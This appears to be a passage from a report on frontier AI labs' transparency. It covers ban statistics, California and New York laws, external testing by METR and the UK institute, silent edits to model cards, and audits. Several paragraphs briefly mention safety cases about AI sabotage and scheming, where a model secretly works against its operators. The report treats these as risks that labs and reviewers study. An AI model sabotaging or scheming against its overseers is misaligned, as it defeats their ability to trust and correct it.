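| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 29 January 2026 | 29 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 23 July 2026 | 23 |

The delay has become shorter each time, but some parts of the page are less recent than others. On 23 July 2026, the newest report on government requests for data still covered the second half of 2025.

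The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic doesn't explain why on the page. One possible reason is that it now counts more kinds of violation. In August 2025 it described the bans as being for breaking its Usage Policy, but by July 2026 it also included violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. Growth in users or in automated abuse could also account for much of the rise.

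Appeals also succeeded more often. Anthropic reversed about 1,000 bans after 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, or roughly 3%. A year later, it reversed 42,000 after 398,000 appeals, or about 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them, but the published totals don't show which.

### What the law now requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system card or model card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

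SB 53 would probably have changed the outcome in two of the 2025 cases. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so if GPT-4.1 was above that threshold, OpenAI couldn't have exempted it by pointing to a stronger model. The law also counts a model as deployed when it is made available for others to use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. A public preview like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would probably count, so a model card published three weeks later would be too late.

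It's less clear that SB 53 would help with a model like GPT-5.4 Pro. If the Pro version is the same trained model using more computing power per question, OpenAI could argue that Pro is neither new nor substantially modified.

SB 53 does little to keep summary pages current. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. But the law doesn't require a page like the Transparency Hub or OpenAI's old hub, so Anthropic can leave Fable 5.2 out of its summaries as long as it has published the required information elsewhere.

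New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already publish frameworks, the bigger change for them is the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. New York will allow 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation.

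## How much of what they publish can an outsider check?

Outsiders can check a small share of the published results by running the same test on the same model. For most claims about weapons, hacking and loss of control, they have to trust the company's account or that of another organisation the company gave access to.

### Tests that outsiders can repeat

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness is one of the easiest to check. The test is open source, so anyone with access to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can send the model the same pairs of requests. Anthropic used another Claude model as the grader, which might favour the style of its own family. Outsiders can repeat the test with a GPT or Gemini model as grader to see whether the score changes. SimpleQA and StrongReject, which OpenAI used on its 2025 hub, are also public.

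Public tests have two limits. Their questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises the score without making the model better. Outsiders can also test only the version on sale, with its filters on, while the companies judge weapons risk partly by testing versions they don't sell, with the safeguards removed.

Outsiders can't repeat a private test. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the conversations in its newer tests for forbidden content private, since they came from users, and other developers could train on them. But readers get only a percentage, without the questions, the answers or the autograder's mistakes. The difference between two models' scores in the same system card is more reliable than either score, because a grader that is too lenient will probably be lenient to both.

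Outsiders can criticise the method of a private test if the company publishes enough about it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, lists this scrutiny as one of the main benefits of publishing. For example, readers of OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra can't see the questions, but they can judge whether OpenAI should have counted refusals as successes.

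### Who tests the models from outside?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave it the final model and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its main safety claims.

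METR discloses in an opening note about its independence that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

These terms are normal for OpenAI. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it reviews and approves testers' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. One contract excerpt it published defines confidential information to include everything a tester produces with an unreleased model. The tester may use that work for non-commercial research, but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval.

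OpenAI's reasons are sensible, since a tester could accidentally reveal an unreleased product or misunderstand how a model works. But a right to approve a report gives OpenAI much more control than a right to correct its errors. If OpenAI refused to approve an unfavourable report, the public would probably never know it existed. The restriction is also tightest on unreleased models, where outside evidence could still affect the decision to release.

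Payment to outside testers is a smaller concern. OpenAI offers to pay all of them and says that payment never depends on the results. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for these evaluations, although OpenAI, Anthropic and others have given it access and free use of their models.

METR has also evaluated several Claude models, including Claude 3.7 in April 2025, and it lists whether each developer took part. It describes the Claude 3.7 evaluation as a partnership, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had no involvement in METR's evaluation of R1. An evaluation without the developer is more independent, but the tester gets no special access.

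The details of that access affect how much a tester can find. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that one company let testers use a model with its safety filters disabled. The longest continuous access before a release was between three and five weeks. Testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, but the company still capped the number. A tester with a week and a low cap could easily miss an ability that takes many attempts to bring out.

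#### Tests by government institutes

The strongest outside confirmation so far of a company's assessment of its own model concerns hacking. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December, reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

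The institute says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. So the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. The result is still good evidence for the rating, because a different organisation reached the same conclusion with its own test.

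It's harder for outsiders to confirm that a model is below a threshold. One successful attack shows that a model has a capability, but a failed one may only mean the testers had too little time or used a poor method. The institute also hasn't published results on this network for Anthropic's or Google's models, though it expects to test other companies' models. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

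The US government has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and CAISI's experts looked for security weaknesses. They later attacked the released version as well.

#### Google's unnamed testers

Google has been the least open of the three about who tests its models. It had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute, but according to Fortune (2025), it didn't answer when asked whether the British or American institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first version of that model's card didn't mention external testing, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

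The same complaint came up over Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog asked why Google hadn't named the outside institutions, and argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts when the model came out. MIT's AI Agent Index similarly notes that Google mentions outside raters for the Gemini app but doesn't name them.

The complaint about unnamed testers is fair, because a named tester can object if a company misdescribes the tester's work, and outsiders can look up the tester's record and funding. Some testers may have reasons to stay anonymous, but METR and the UK institute publish under their own names.

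The Gemini 4 Argon report covers external testing more clearly. It has a general section on independent testing, another on Google DeepMind's work with other third parties, and separate sections of about a page each on outside tests of weapons, hacking and manipulation. The part that assesses loss of control against Google's capability levels has no section on outside tests, although the UK institute and METR both study that kind of risk.

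Google also promises little about future testing. In its April 2026 safety framework, the company says it may involve outside parties "as needed". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that Google doesn't explain when it would involve them, what they would do or what information they would get.

### What can the figures on banned accounts show?

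Some disclosures are internal counts that nobody outside the company can repeat, such as Anthropic's precise-looking figures on banned accounts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
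| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its figures and may receive some appeals in one period but decide them in a later one. Nearly all of the rise in successful appeals came between the last two periods, although the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%.

The table can't show how many bans were wrong. If every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, there were 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably far too high, since spammers have little reason to appeal. But some wrongly banned people will have given up or opened a new account, so the true number is probably above 42,000.

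Anthropic had widened its stated grounds for bans by January 2026, which could explain part of the increase during 2025. It doesn't explain the jump to 11.4 million bans well, because Anthropic used the same wording in July 2026. A breakdown of bans by reason would make the increases much easier to explain, and Anthropic could publish one without revealing how it detects abuse.

Anthropic breaks down its reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material by category. It made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, but the three categories on the page add up to 14,825. The missing 254 may belong to a category that Anthropic left out. The total is about three times the 5,005 for the previous half-year, but the two figures may not be comparable because Anthropic counted "pieces of content" in 2025 and "reports" in 2026. The clearing house receives these reports, so it could check the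 total. No outside body has a similar record of Anthropic's bans.

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and successful appeals, though outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its separate page on data requests and content moderation. Google describes monitoring and account enforcement in less than a page of the Gemini 4 Argon report. Neither OpenAI's Deployment safety site nor Google DeepMind's index of model cards has counts of bans and successful appeals on its front page, so Anthropic discloses more about enforcement.

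### How do the companies record corrections?

An outsider who wants to hold a company to a statement needs to know whether the company has changed it. OpenAI makes this fairly easy when it changes a model, because it publishes a new card or addendum with its own date and keeps the original available for comparison.

Google edits model cards after publishing them. In the 16 April 2025 version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised in the opening paragraph to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". By the 9 May version, it had removed that sentence and added one saying that it may update model cards from time to time. The new date at the top was the only sign that the paragraph had changed. Google has since published such reports for other models, but readers of the May version couldn't tell from it that Google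 had promised them regularly. Outsiders can still compare the two versions because another website kept a copy of the April wording.

Google DeepMind gives one date for each card in its index and doesn't list earlier versions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the date is 27 June 2025, so a visitor can't tell that Google had already revised the card in April and May.

Google DeepMind sometimes edits a model card without changing its date. A copy of the Gemini 3.7 Flash card from 15 August 2026 describes improvements to the model's reasoning. By 3 September, the company had added "support for agentic video understanding" to the same sentence. Both copies give the publication date as "August 2026", and in November the index still listed 13 August as the date of the last update. This edit is harmless, but the same practice would hide a change to a safety result. A short list of changes at the end of each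 card would fix the problem.

Anthropic makes its past disclosures easier to check on some pages than on others. It links to archived copies of its old enforcement figures, so readers can see that the grounds for bans changed. The Hub's model summaries have no such links, and an outdated risk estimate for Claude Opus 5 stayed there without a note.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Many of the most important claims, including some in Anthropic's Risk Reports, are judgements about a lot of evidence, and no single test could confirm them. The company began with a 2025 pilot on sabotage, meaning harm a model causes by working against the people who run it. Anthropic (2025) based its argument mainly on Claude Opus 4, which it had studied especially closely. It also set out conditions under which the argument would cover later models, and decided that Claude Opus 4.1 met them.

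The safety case took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, according to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The resulting 60-page report describes nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Readers can judge whether its argument makes sense, but not whether those people gave accurate information or whether the team left out something important.

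An outside reviewer with access to the company could check more of this. Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions, and the GovAI researcher contrasts this with Google's vaguer wording. That is a weaker promise than having every report reviewed. External review is more valuable if the reviewers can publish their disagreements, because the public has only the company's word that a private review took place.

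*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. The reviewers found new problems serious enough to affect what the safety case covered and how far anyone could use it to make decisions. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to find problems in it.

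Because anyone can download and modify gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can therefore see where the company and the reviewers disagreed.

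### Can readers trace a verdict back to its evidence?

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that readers should be able to follow a company's reasoning from a test result to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. When a step is missing, readers get a summary of the company's judgement that they can only partly connect to the decision. The study's examples include GPT-4, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't cover the longer documents published in 2026.

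OpenAI's biology rating for GPT-6 Astra meets this standard fairly well. Readers can see how the scores and thresholds lead to the rating of High, though they still have to accept OpenAI's view that these are the right tests.

Anthropic's verdicts on whether its models could help create new biological weapons are harder to follow. Outsiders can't watch the sessions with human testers that mattered most for Claude Mythos 5.1, or see how many failures would have been too few. To check the verdict on Claude Sonnet 5.5, they have to start with the evidence on Claude Opus 5.5.

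The criticism is partly right. In the better documents, readers can usually find out which evidence a company relied on, but it is much harder to see why the company thought that evidence was enough. This difficulty matters most when a model is close to a threshold.

The companies have reasons to withhold some details. A full account of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon, and test questions soon lose their value once published. OpenAI also wants to protect its intellectual property and unreleased models. These reasons justify withholding the questions and the most dangerous answers, but they are much less convincing for withholding the number of experts who took part, the names of testers who agree to be named, or the score that would have changed the verdict.

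Companies can also show sensitive evidence to a few trusted outsiders, and several already share details of their tests with government institutes. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A required audit has an advantage over voluntary testing because a company can't skip it when the results might be embarrassing. Its value will depend on what the auditors examine and how much the public learns. If auditors checked only whether a company had followed its own framework, they could say little about Google's promise to involve outsiders "as needed", since Google could keep that promise without involving anyone. With access to the test records, they could also judge whether the evidence supported the company's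 verdict, which is a harder question.
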